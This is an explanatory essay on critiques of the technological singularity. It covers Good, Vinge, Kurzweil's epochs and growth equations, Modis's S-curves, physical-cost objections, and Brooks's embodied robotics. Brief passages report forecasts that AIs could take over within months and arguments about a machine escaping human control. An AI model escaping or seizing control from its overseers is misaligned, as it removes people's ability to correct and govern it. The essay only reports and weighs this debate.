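# Critiques of the singularity as an ascent through abstraction, and the case for grounding AI in physical cost

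## What the singularity narrative claims and what its critics object to

The technological singularity is a predicted period of technological change so fast that people cannot foresee what follows it. In most versions, machines more intelligent than humans cause it. The usual mechanism is an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which each generation of artificial intelligence (AI) designs a better successor faster than the last one did. Recursive self-improvement is a broader term for any case in which AI does the research that improves AI, even if the gains taper off.

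*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) sorts published critiques of the singularity into doubts about its growth assumptions, proposed bottlenecks, limits on how far a system can improve itself, and objections to the rhetoric of catastrophe. The philosophical core of the bottleneck critique is that believers in the singularity mistake abstraction for progress. On this view, real capability requires energy, hardware, experiments, time and failed attempts, however clever the machine.

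### Good's argument

The classic statement comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. His argument takes only a few lines, and it leaves two premises (5 and 6 below) unstated:

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
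2. By definition, it outdoes any human at every intellectual activity.
3. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
4. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any human can.
5. Each better machine can design a better one still, and the gains do not dwindle along the way.
6. Someone, or the machine itself, can turn each design into a working machine fast enough to keep the series going.

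Conclusion: there will be an intelligence explosion, and it will leave human intelligence far behind.

Steps 2 to 4 are close to true by definition, though step 4 compares the machine with a single person, and no single person designs a modern computer. Most of the dispute is about steps 5 and 6. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that repetition is only implicit in Good's wording. Construction is also only implicit, because Good writes of designing machines, which would still have to be built.

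On premise 1, Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, but he was wrong about the date. He expected a jump past human level because he thought that if a machine of ordinary human ability were possible, one at double the price would probably be ultraintelligent.

Good considered cost, which makes him an awkward target for critics who accuse the whole tradition of ignoring the material world. He estimated that simulating a brain's neurons at ten dollars each would cost about a hundred billion dollars. He measured the machine's value in units of the economist John Maynard Keynes, whose value to the world one estimate had put at £100,000 million or more. He wrote that the machine might be worth a million Keyneses, but that investors were unlikely to advance more than a thousandth of a Keynes. He expected it to learn as a child does,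 by reward and punishment, with senses and some means of acting, and he thought it would be easier to educate if it were "somewhat of a robot". But his estimates cover only the first machine. He gave none for its successors, and remarked only in passing that a machine could improve itself by "acquiring new equipment".

### Vinge's four routes

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made "singularity" the popular name for the event. His own bibliography gives a January 1983 column in the magazine *Omni* as his first use of the idea in print. The influential version is *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a NASA symposium, in which Vinge described four ways to get there:

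- Engineers develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- Links between people and computers become so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He also offered a reason for the speed, which Good had not really done. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection, which tests variations in the real world one generation at a time. Humans can run "what if's" in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A machine that ran such simulations at far higher speed would create a gap as large as the one between humans and other animals.

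This is the step that critics of abstraction most need to answer. Its weakness is that a simulation can work out the consequences of what is already known but cannot supply a measurement that nobody has made. How much that matters depends on how much of the knowledge needed for progress already exists but hasn't been used, which surely varies a great deal between fields.

Vinge had doubts of his own. He expected the software to need "lots of false starts and experimentation". He also reported a minority view that single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed. On that view, the computers of 1992 might have been short of a brain's computing power by a factor of ten billion. If so, he wrote, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the increasingly complex design work, and runaway progress would never start. In 2007 he gave a talk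 titled "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?"

### The versions people hold now

The superintelligent computer is the only one of Vinge's four routes that still dominates the debate. Compact's *Reification and the Consciousness of the Tech Bro* gives a Marxist explanation, that people under capitalism tend to see the product of their own labour as an independent power ruling over them, and the awakened computer best fits this tendency. The same essay argues that closer links between people and computers better describe what has happened since 1993. A simpler explanation for the computer's dominance is that Good's loop has partly begun. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published in September 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported that its systems were completing 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision,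 up from 1% five months earlier.

That paper also contains the first half of the current claim. Only thousands of people work on frontier AI research. Developers can run many copies of an AI system in parallel, so automation could add the equivalent of millions more researchers, who would then help to build better successors. Years of progress might shrink into months or less. This claim is more modest than a machine redesigning itself overnight, and it has serious backing. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, co-wrote the paper. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic were also co-authors.

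The other half of the claim is that what happens in AI research will also happen in everything else. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best human experts in every field by 2030. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, relays a warning from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that AIs could take over within six to twelve months.

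The two halves should be considered separately because AI research happens largely on computers, where a copied researcher can get to work at once, while "every field" includes surgery, farming and building power stations. A critic could accept everything in the GovAI paper about AI research and still think that Patel ignores most of the work in setting a date for the rest.

The economist Noah Smith, introducing a sceptical essay by the futurist Ramez Naam, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), describes belief in a fast takeoff, which the critics dispute, as widespread among AI researchers, entrepreneurs and people who work on AI safety. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi find this scandalous. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), they call the singularity a dream of the 1990s, decades older than the large language models (systems trained on vast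 bodies of text) that now seem to embody it. The age of a forecast is a poor reason to reject it, since a forecast has to be made before the event to be worth having. Their account of abstraction is more useful.

### Three meanings of abstraction

The word "abstraction" does at least three jobs in this dispute, and people on both sides slide between them.

In its plainest sense, abstraction means leaving out detail. A shopper can use the price of a loaf of bread to decide whether to buy it without knowing about the rain, the baker's rent or the cost of diesel. Farrell and Shalizi call such simplified representations "coarse-grainings" and count prices, censuses and language models among them. Animals, institutions and scientific theories all leave out some detail of their surroundings, so an AI's use of abstractions cannot in itself be an objection to it. Problems can arise when the omitted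 detail matters. Farrell and Shalizi note that statistical models achieve good performance in common situations by performing worse in rare ones, and may give no signal that they have encountered a rare one.

Abstraction can also mean moving up a hierarchy of representations. Someone listening to a friend's story turns sounds into words and words into sentences, and a week later remembers the meaning but hardly any of the wording. Good used speech as his example too, and explained that moving up the hierarchy reduces the number of associations needed. If a hundred different statements can express each thought, linking two thoughts through their wordings takes 100 × 100, or 10,000, associations, while linking their meanings takes one. This saving makes it understandable that someone might describe the history of intelligence as a similar climb, as the inventor Ray Kurzweil does with his six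 epochs. But Good also saw that higher levels help interpret lower ones. A listener often cannot settle which sound she heard until she has worked out the word from its context. Every firm decision on the way up also discards information, and a higher level, though easier to work with, still depends on the lower ones for its evidence.

The remaining meaning is that thought is independent of matter. A song copied from a phone to a laptop is the same song, and many people think minds are like this. Vinge reports general agreement at a 1992 workshop that minds can exist in something other than living tissue. But it is a mistake to conclude that matter hardly counts because a mind can run on different kinds of it. Nobody can hear the song without a device to play it, and a mind that could run on silicon would still need the silicon, the electricity and the factory.

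Enthusiasts may see how much a good model can leave out and wrongly conclude that a good enough model doesn't need to be checked against the world. Critics make a related mistake when they argue that abstraction cannot produce progress because every abstraction loses something. Every abstraction does lose something, but abstraction can still produce progress, as when engineers use mathematics to build bridges.

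### What things cost, and the four objections

Physical cost means what a result consumes in the world. It comes in several kinds:

- Energy: computers need electricity to run and to keep cool, and physics sets a minimum energy for erasing each bit of information, one of the constraints in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025).
- Hardware: an AI needs chips, and the supply of chips depends on how fast factories can make them and operators can install them.
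- Materials: in The Blaze's *GOD-TIER AI?*, the engineer and essayist Stephen Pimentel points to rare minerals and global supply chains, which no one can summon with code.
- Experiments: somebody has to make the measurements. Good expected tests of his own theory to be "laborious and expensive".
- Waiting time: the stubborn part is serial time, which running more copies in parallel cannot shorten. Ten thousand copies of an agronomist wait as long for the wheat as one does.
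- Failed attempts: most candidate drugs, designs and training runs come to nothing, and the few successes have to pay for them.

Money can buy more electricity, more chips and more experiments run in parallel, but it does less to shorten steps that must happen one after another. People who expect an intelligence explosion can therefore accept that it will be extremely expensive. They can less easily accept that these steps will take a long time, because their whole claim is that the explosion will be fast.

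Four objections draw on these costs:

- Thinking does not replace experiment. Nobody can reason their way to facts that the existing evidence leaves open, and the technology writer Kevin Kelly calls the belief that they can "thinkism".
- Computation is itself physical. Thought that runs on chips can grow only as fast as people or machines can make, power and cool the chips, or get more out of the ones they have.
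- Skill needs feedback from real tasks. A system that practises only where its developer can check the answers may excel there and stay clumsy at work whose results show up only in use.
- A mind needs something at stake. On this view, a system that loses nothing by being wrong lacks the source from which living things get meaning and restraint.

Many critics of the singularity raise none of these objections. James O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that the story serves the companies that tell it, and that its theorists relied on pure logic with too little regard for evidence. Both charges may be fair, but they concern the people making the forecast and don't show any limit on what a machine can do.

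### Impossible, slower, or dependent on the world

Each of the four objections can support conclusions of very different strength, and critics often claim a stronger conclusion than they have argued for.

The boldest conclusion is that an intelligence explosion is impossible, and to establish it a critic has to show that AI will hit a low ceiling. Ord lists many possible ceilings. Silicon chips and neural networks have limits, training data leaves out much that people never put into words, and the ascent may stall early because of a flaw in the AI that begins it. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments and would still face chaotic systems it could not predict. But a ceiling far above human ability leaves room for nearly everything Good described. Pimentel correctly observes that some problems are provably intractable, but they are intractable for humans too.

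A more moderate criticism is that the process will be slower than its believers claim. Ord makes this precise by asking how long one trip round the feedback loop takes. Redesigning the software that surrounds a model might take seconds. Designing a better way to do a model's initial training takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. The quick loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so on their own they would probably soon run out of improvements. If the time per trip cannot fall below some floor, growth cannot approach infinity by a fixed date, though it could still be extremely fast by any ordinary standard. Critics who predict a slower process therefore need to say how much slower. Pimentel argues against a machine that escapes human control in "mere hours", and that argument may not apply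 to the timescale of months in the GovAI paper.

Someone can also hold that an explosion could happen, and quickly, but only if the system has contact with the world through laboratories, factories or real users it can learn from. This is the easiest of the three conclusions to defend, and it concedes the most, because developers can set out to supply whatever is missing. Showing that self-improving AI needs this contact does not show that an explosion is impossible, but Pimentel's essay infers one from the other. It concludes that "the god-machine is not coming," though its best passage shows only that someone must still fabricate a chip after an AI has designed it, which establishes a dependence and probably a delay.

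The same reply applies to the objection about stakes as to the others. If a mind needs something to lose, an engineer may try to build one that has it. Good had already accepted much of this dependence on the world in 1965, when he wanted his machine to have senses, a means of acting and new equipment, and he did not think it undermined his argument.

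## Kurzweil's six epochs: progress told as a climb to higher levels of abstraction

Good wrote about one machine and its successors, while Ray Kurzweil wrote a history of the whole universe that ends in a similar feedback loop. Kurzweil built early systems for reading text and recognising speech, and later joined Google. In *The Six Epochs*, Kurzweil (2005) describes evolution as the creation of "patterns of increasing order". Each stage uses the previous stage's ways of processing information to build the next, which he calls indirection. His account is probably the fullest statement of the singularity narrative, and it includes equations and dates that people can check.

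### What each epoch adds

1. Physics and chemistry: atoms form and join into molecules, whose structures hold the first information. Carbon matters most because it can bond in four directions.
2. Biology: some molecules begin to copy themselves, and DNA keeps a record of evolution's experiments.
3. Brains: animals take in information through their senses and store it in neural patterns. Humans eventually build abstract models of the world and work out what would follow from changing it.
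4. Technology: humans, who have thumbs as well as reason, turn thoughts into tools. Some of the tools, from papyrus to hard drives, store and process information themselves.
5. Merger: human thought joins with the speed, memory and easy copying of machines. The Singularity begins here.
6. The universe wakes up: intelligence spreads out from Earth and rearranges matter and energy to compute as densely as physics allows.

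In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil places humanity in the fourth epoch. He expects the fifth to begin in 2029, when a machine passes the Turing test, meaning that judges who question it by text cannot tell it from a person. By 2045, he expects people to have connected their brains to computers and become millions of times more intelligent. His Singularity is therefore closer to Vinge's union of people and computers than to a machine that surpasses people.

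The list describes what each epoch added but not what it consumed, although Kurzweil's dates give some idea of how much time was needed. About ten billion years passed between the first atoms and the first self-copying molecules on Earth, partly because stars had to form and die to make the heavier elements that life needs. Life took another 2.9 billion years to become multicellular. Natural selection built up the record in DNA largely through organisms dying or failing to breed.

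### Information and the things that carry it

In *The Singularity Is Near*, which opens with the six epochs, Kurzweil calls himself a "patternist", someone who sees patterns of information as the fundamental reality. He points out that the particles in his body change within weeks, while their pattern continues.

The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles had already examined the origins of this way of thinking in *How We Became Posthuman* (1999). In the 1940s the mathematicians Claude Shannon and Norbert Wiener defined information in terms of probability, so that a less likely message carries more information. The definition ignored what the message meant and whether it travelled by wire, radio or paper. Engineers had a good reason for this, since they wanted a quantity that stayed the same across every kind of equipment. Researchers in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in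 animals and machines, set the medium aside to make the mathematics manageable. Hayles criticizes them and their readers for later treating information as something that really exists apart from any medium, with bodies as interchangeable containers for it.

Hayles accepts simplification, but she objects when someone derives a simple pattern from a messy world and then treats the pattern as the original and the world as a copy. Kurzweil's epochs are open to this objection because they describe the history of matter as a series of places where information has been stored. Even if Kurzweil is wrong about what is fundamental, his forecast of what machines will do could still be right, just as an engineer who believes the world is made of information can still build a good computer.

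The objection is more damaging to Kurzweil's claims about survival. The science writer Adam Becker reports in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) that Kurzweil keeps fifty boxes of his late father's letters, music and bills, and hopes that a future AI will combine them with DNA and other people's memories to recreate his father. Whatever the boxes don't contain would have to come from elsewhere, probably from guesswork. Kurzweil has also recognized how much a medium can matter. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he notes how hard it is to recover data from a reel of tape made for a 1970 minicomputer, and says that a stored mind would last only as long as someone kept copying it into current formats.

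### Why more layers should mean more abstract thought

The step from the fourth epoch to the fifth depends on Kurzweil's theory of the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain that does most of human reasoning. In his 2012 book *How to Create a Mind*, he proposed that the neocortex consists of some 300 million pattern recognisers, each made of about a hundred neurons and all working in much the same way. Low-level recognisers respond to the strokes of a letter, those above them to whole letters, and those higher still to words. Recognisers near the top respond to things like irony. Signals also travel downwards, as in Good's account of speech.

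If abstract thought comes from the upper levels of such a hierarchy, adding levels should allow thought that is more abstract. Kurzweil wants to add them in the 2030s by linking the neocortex to artificial neurons in remote computers. He expects this to produce ideas that people today cannot imagine, much as other mammals cannot imagine algebra.

Kurzweil first heard the case for extra layers in 1964 from Frank Rosenblatt, the inventor of the Perceptron, an early neural network with one layer. It could recognise a printed letter that Kurzweil had partly covered, but it did badly when he changed the letter's size or font. Rosenblatt thought that feeding the output through more layers would fix this, but he had not tried it, and he died in 1971. Kurzweil says many-layered networks needed more computing power and training examples than anyone could afford until the mid-2010s. The amount of computing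 a dollar could buy rose about 2.8 billion-fold between 1969 and 2016.

Rosenblatt was right about layers, but the hardware and data his idea needed weren't available for another half century. An added layer contains no knowledge until it is trained, and training requires a source of examples. The same would presumably be true of artificial layers joined to a brain.

One of Kurzweil's examples shows that repetition can bring progress while reducing abstract thought. Someone learning to catch a ball has to think about it at first. With practice, control shifts to the cerebellum, an older part of the brain that holds more neurons than the neocortex. The cerebellum moves the hand to keep it in a familiar relation to the ball, with no need to solve equations. Kurzweil says players perform better when they need less conscious effort.

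### The growth model

The epochs say that progress should accelerate but not by how much. For that, Kurzweil (2005), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, offers a model with two main quantities. V is the speed of computing that a fixed sum of money buys. W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. He makes two assumptions:

V = c₁W (better knowledge gives proportionally faster computers)

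dW/dt = c₂V (faster computers add knowledge proportionally faster)

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so knowledge grows at a rate proportional to itself. The solution is W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t), where W₀ is the knowledge at the start. Since V is proportional to W, computing speed grows exponentially too.

Kurzweil then adds N, the resources that people devote to computing, and assumes that N also grows exponentially. The second equation becomes dW/dt = c₂NV, so the growth rate of knowledge is c₁c₂N, which rises exponentially. He calls the result double exponential growth. The model therefore includes spending on computers, but as something that always increases by itself.

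Kurzweil calls the first assumption conservative, and he has a point, because improvements in circuits, chip layout and algorithms often multiply one another's effects, so speed might rise faster than knowledge does. The second assumption is much bolder. Under it, doubling the speed of computers always doubles the flow of new knowledge, however much people have already discovered, and nobody ever has to wait for anything except a calculation.

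Suppose instead that discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. A simple model of this is dW/dt = cWᵃ, where W is knowledge and the exponent a measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. Kurzweil's basic model has a = 1. Each case in the table starts with knowledge growing at 10% a year.

| Exponent a | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
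| ½ | 8.3 years | 11.7 years | 16.6 years | Growth continues, but ever more slowly in percentage terms |
| 1 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | Exponential growth |
| 2 | 5 years | 2.5 years | 1.25 years | Infinite knowledge after ten years |

Kurzweil shows that exponents above 1 all lead to infinity at a definite date. He rejects that outcome because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine with finite matter and energy. He does not work through exponents below 1, which most of the sceptics' arguments rely on.

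The model also leaves out experiments. Suppose new knowledge needs both computing and experiments, and let E be the rate at which laboratories can run experiments. Then dW/dt = kVᵃE^(1−a), with a between 0 and 1. If E stays fixed, this is the slowing case again. If E grows by 3% a year, knowledge eventually grows by 3% a year too. Faster computers would raise the level of knowledge but not its long-run growth rate, which depends on how fast E grows.

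A believer in the singularity can answer that AI will design and run the laboratories too. If E then grows in proportion to W, growth is exponential again. The disagreement is about whether machine intelligence can speed up experiments as much as it speeds up calculation, which equations about computers can't settle.

### The evidence from prices

Kurzweil's best reply to the charge that he ignores physical cost is that his main evidence is a measure of cost. The 2001 essay plots the computing speed that $1,000, adjusted for inflation, would buy for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. To stay in business over the long run, a manufacturer has to charge enough to cover materials, electricity, factories, wages and failed designs. If the price of a calculation keeps falling, people have found ways to cover all those costs with less money per calculation. He can make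 the same point about genetics, where the cost of reading a person's genome fell by about 99.997% between 2005 and 2024.

This reply is strong for computing itself but weaker for everything people hope to do with it, since a cheap calculation about a drug does not make the drug trial cheaper.

The price record also tests the model. In Kurzweil's data, the doubling time fell from three years in the early twentieth century to two years around 1960 and one year by 2001, which was his evidence for double exponential growth. The curve he fitted to these data implies that a dollar would buy about 220,000 times more computing in 2023 than in 2005. Kurzweil gives the actual figure as about 11,200 times, with a doubling time of sixteen months. Progress was still very fast, and the twentyfold shortfall sets his forecast back by only about six years, but growth slowed when the model predicted it would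 speed up. Spending on computing kept rising over the same period, so the model's growth rate, c₁c₂N, should have risen with it. The rate fell instead, so the constants must have shrunk, as they would if discoveries were becoming harder.

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis goes further in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), arguing that natural growth always follows an S-curve, which starts out like an exponential and then flattens as it nears a ceiling. The equation for this curve is dX/dt = αX(1 − X/M), where M is the ceiling. While X is small compared with M, the term in brackets is close to 1, so the growth is hard to distinguish from an exponential. Modis calculates that the S-curve and the exponential differ by 15% only when growth has reached 13% of the ceiling.

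Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but replies that when one flattens another takes over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes. Modis answers that a chain of S-curves lies along a larger S-curve, which must flatten too. He is surely right that there is a ceiling somewhere, but the limits he predicted were too low. In 2012 he expected the number of transistors on a microprocessor to rise less than eightfold, to about 25 billion, before levelling off. By 2021 Apple was selling a processor with 57 billion. He also expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to stop growing for a while at 33% of the population, but within ten years nearly two-thirds of the world was online.

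### The line on the milestone chart

Kurzweil charts the epochs separately from the price data. For each milestone, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, he plots how long ago it happened against the time until the next one. Both scales are logarithmic, so each step along them means ten times as many years. The points fall roughly on a straight line, with the gaps between milestones shrinking from two billion years to fourteen years.

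Critics object that Kurzweil chose milestones that would produce the line. He replies that he found the same pattern in fifteen lists of key events, from sources that include the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan. This answers the objection, although Modis compiled two of the fifteen lists himself.

It does not answer the objection that everyone who made the lists lived at the recent end of history, and people remember recent events in finer detail. Suppose someone picks one event from a billion years ago, one from a hundred million, one from ten million and so on. The gaps are 900 million years, 90 million, 9 million, and the chart shows a perfectly straight line whatever the events were. Becker makes the related point that the chart shows a countdown to the present, not an exponential trend. A historian who made the same chart in 1900 would have found everything speeding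 up towards 1900. The choice of events is also biased towards humans, since several of the milestones are branches of the primate family tree that matter mainly to them.

In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis tried to test the trend. He calculated that exponential growth would have brought new milestones of similar importance in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and he saw none. Someone else might count the smartphone, gene editing or deep learning, so the trend can't be tested without a rule for what qualifies as a milestone.

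Kurzweil's claims about the overall pace of change run into similar trouble. He wrote that the twentieth century's progress equalled about twenty years at the rate of the year 2000, and that the world would make that much progress again by 2014 and again in the seven years after that. So by 2021 people should have lived through twice as much technological change since 2000 as in the whole twentieth century, which brought antibiotics, aeroplanes, nuclear power and the computer. Technological change has no agreed unit, but this is very hard to believe. The historian Michael Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, says that the reasoning becomes absurd if taken literally. If each interval were half the last, infinite progress would arrive in 2028. Kurzweil's underlying rule is milder, because a rate that doubles every decade never becomes infinite.

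### An industrial singularity and a religious one

Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi say in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that the Singularity began two centuries ago, with the Industrial Revolution, and that AI is a further stage of it. Kurzweil's fourth epoch runs continuously from stone tools to computers, but Farrell and Shalizi see a break around 1800 and credit much of it to institutions. Steam and electricity transformed production because markets and bureaucracies also came to coordinate millions of strangers through abstractions such as prices.

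This is a useful correction to a story in which tools seem to produce better tools without anyone organising the work. It is weaker as an argument against a future singularity, since one great break in history does not rule out another. Industrialisation even shows that growth can jump to a much higher rate and stay there. But that jump took many decades and a great deal of coal, so it is better evidence that a singularity would come more slowly than that it is impossible.

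Other critics see a religious story in the Singularity. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* calls the movement a cult and repeats the joke that the Singularity is the "rapture of the geeks". Kurzweil himself used religious language in the 2001 essay, writing that evolution moves towards "our conception of God" without ever reaching it, and that freeing thought from its biological limits is a spiritual quest. Some religious believers welcome the comparison. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Accelerating Change*, for example, finds the same acceleration of history in scripture.

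But an idea's origin does not settle whether it is true. Georges Lemaître, who proposed that the universe expanded from a single "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest, and some physicists suspected him of trying to bring the Creation into physics. The evidence later supported him. Kurzweil says that destiny is his description of the outcome and that his forecasts rest on economics. When his company sold speech-recognition software, the previous version fetched perhaps a quarter of the current one's price, and the version before that was worthless. Companies had to improve the software or close. Whether that explanation is correct does not depend on theology. A religious motive can still justify extra care with the forecasts that the forecaster most wants to come true.

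### The forecasts in late 2026

Kurzweil has made dated predictions since 1990. By his own count in 2010, 86% were accurate, but Becker notes that some independent estimates are much lower.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer beats the best human at chess | 1990 | 2000 | Happened in 1997 |
| Drones are common in war | 1999 | 2009 | Happened |
| A machine passes the Turing test | 1999 | 2029 | Machines have passed short versions; Kurzweil's own rules are stricter |
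| Life expectancy rises by more than a year every year | 2001 | About 2011 | No country has sustained this |
| Scientists understand in detail how every brain region works | 2005 | About 2025 | Not close |
| Nanotechnology makes almost any product from cheap raw materials | 2005 | 2020s | Not close |

Kurzweil has predicted progress in AI better than most experts. Researchers surveyed in 2018 expected human-level machine intelligence around 2060, when Kurzweil had been predicting 2029 for nearly twenty years. In October 2014, the MIT scientist Tomaso Poggio guessed that machines were at least two decades from describing the contents of a picture. The next month, Google showed a system that could do it. AI systems are now proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, so 2029 looks like a realistic estimate and possibly a late one.

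Kurzweil's worst misses concern bodies, molecules and factories, and include some of the forecasts in which he had the most personal stake. He now expects people's remaining life expectancy to start growing faster than they age around 2029, eighteen years later than his 2001 essay implied. Hope may explain part of the error, but medicine also has a delay that software mostly avoids. At a conference in 2003, James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, predicted that within fifty years a drug would let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. Kurzweil replied that researchers had already done this in mice by blocking a single gene, and that drugs for people would be available in five to ten years. More than twenty years later, nobody sells such a drug. The leading weight-loss drugs are effective, but they work largely by making people want to eat less.

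## Brooks's robots: intelligence built up from a body in the world

Each of Kurzweil's six epochs handles information at a higher level than the one before. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought AI researchers had started at too high a level. He once directed MIT's AI laboratory and has founded several robotics companies, including iRobot. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2026), Brooks has spent much of his career on embodied intelligence, the idea that true intelligence comes from interaction with the physical world. If he is right, a machine in a data centre cannot become more intelligent by thinking alone, because each advance has to start with a body and a lot of trial and error.

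### The physical grounding hypothesis

Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, attacked the symbol system hypothesis, the view that intelligence consists of operating on symbols by rules that ignore what the symbols mean. In a standard exercise of the time, a program received a list of facts about boxes, bananas and what was above what, and worked out how a monkey could use a box to reach the bananas. Brooks pointed out that a program deciding whether the bananas were rotten would need quite different facts. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he accepted that intelligence involves abstraction, and argued that the hard part of intelligence was choosing what to leave out. He objected that researchers were doing this by hand before the program started, instead of having the machine do it.

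Brooks proposed instead that an intelligent system must have its representations grounded in the physical world, which he called the physical grounding hypothesis. The system has to get all its knowledge from physical sensors and express all its goals as physical action, so typed input and output do not count. In Brooks's phrase, "the world is its own best model". It is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot that needs to know where a chair is can look again.

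Brooks said that a robot may well contain partial models of the world, in reply to the many readers who thought he was banning internal representations altogether. A later history of his 1991 paper, also titled *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes this reply.

The hypothesis combines two claims, and one could be true without the other. The strong claim is that language and reasoning depend on the ability to sense and move, so engineers must build that ability first. The weak claim is only about physical skill, and holds that a system cannot act competently in the world unless contact with the world has shaped it.

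### How the robot Allen worked

Brooks called his design the subsumption architecture. It consists of layers, and each layer connects sensors to motors and produces some complete behaviour by itself. His first robot, Allen, had sonar, which measures distance by timing echoes, and odometry, which estimates the robot's movement from the turning of its wheels. It had three layers:

- Avoid: this layer reads the sonar and treats each echo as a push away from whatever caused it. The push weakens with the square of the distance. If a wall one metre to the left pushes the robot right with a strength of 1, a person two metres to the right pushes it left with a strength of ¼, and the robot moves right. If the combined push is too weak, it stays put. A separate reflex halts the robot when something is directly in front of it as it moves forward.
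- Wander: about every ten seconds, this layer picks a random direction. It adds the push from nearby obstacles to that direction and sends the result onwards, replacing the avoid layer's own command. The halt reflex carries on as before.
- Explore: this layer uses the sonar to find a distant place and sets a heading towards it, which replaces the random one. The push from obstacles still bends the robot's path, so Allen rarely goes exactly where this layer points it. The layer therefore uses odometry to check where the robot has really gone, and sends down a correction.

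A higher layer overrides a lower one by tapping into the wire that carries the lower layer's messages. Each message from the higher layer replaces the lower layer's messages for two ticks of the clock, or about 0.08 seconds on most of Brooks's robots. The higher layer has to keep sending messages to stay in control. If the explore layer breaks down, the wander layer regains control in about a tenth of a second, and the robot still doesn't hit the furniture.

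A later robot, Herbert, took empty drink cans from people's desks, although its behaviours exchanged no messages inside the computer. One behaviour steered the robot until its arm faced a can. The arm began to move when its own controller detected that the wheels had stopped. The fingers closed when something broke an infrared beam between them, so Herbert would also take a can that a person put there.

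These robots worked in cluttered offices with very little computing power. But Brooks listed getting more than about a dozen behaviours to work together as an unsolved problem, and nobody has since achieved language or mathematics by adding more such layers.

### The argument from evolutionary time

Brooks drew nearly the opposite lesson from the history that Kurzweil told as an ascent. He assumed that evolution spent longest on the hardest problems. The table gives his dates and shows where each would fall if the history of life were scaled to one day.

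| Arrival | Brooks's date (years ago) | Time on a 24-hour clock |
|---|---|---|
| Single cells | 3.5 billion | Midnight, at the start |
| Photosynthetic plants | 2.5 billion | 6:51 am |
| Fish and other vertebrates | 550 million | 8:14 pm |
| Mammals | 250 million | 10:17 pm |
| Immediate predecessors of the great apes | 18 million | 11:53 pm |
| Humans in roughly their present form | 2.5 million | One minute to midnight |
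| Agriculture | 19,000 in the 1990 paper, 10,000 in the 1991 one | The last half-second |
| Writing | Under 5,000 | The last eighth of a second |

Some of these dates are wrong by current estimates, but the proportions are about right. Brooks concluded that language, reason and expert knowledge are "all rather simple" once a creature can move, sense its surroundings and keep itself alive.

The time a trait took to evolve is weak evidence of how hard it is to build. Mathematical ability, for example, may have appeared late because natural selection didn't favor it earlier. Engineers also find it easy to build some things that never evolved, such as radio. Brooks considered another objection, that symbols were the key invention because progress sped up once they appeared, so AI researchers could skip the earlier stages and start with symbols. He answered that symbol-based robots performed worse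 than his. That was a reasonable answer in 1990, but better machines could reverse the comparison.

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is fairly easy to make a computer play draughts or take an intelligence test as well as an adult, but very hard to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He explained this with the same evolutionary history, arguing that people find seeing and walking effortless because these abilities have been evolving for so long. This observation, known as Moravec's paradox, supports the idea that physical skill is hard. But it is awkward for the strong form of Brooks's hypothesis, because a computer that plays excellent draughts but cannot cross a room has a high-level skill without the lower-level ones that are supposed to come first.

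### A Chinese dictionary and an octopus

Philosophers and linguists have made a similar argument about words. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition she looks up consists of more characters she doesn't know. Someone who already speaks another language might eventually work out what the words mean, but someone learning a first language this way never would. Harnad thought a computer manipulating symbols by their shapes alone was in the same position as the first-language learner.

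He also proposed a remedy, in which the system learns to recognise some basic categories with its senses, attaches symbols to them, and defines other symbols in terms of these. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes", and will recognise a zebra when she first sees one. On this account, a little direct contact with the world can ground many words, which is a much milder requirement than Brooks's.

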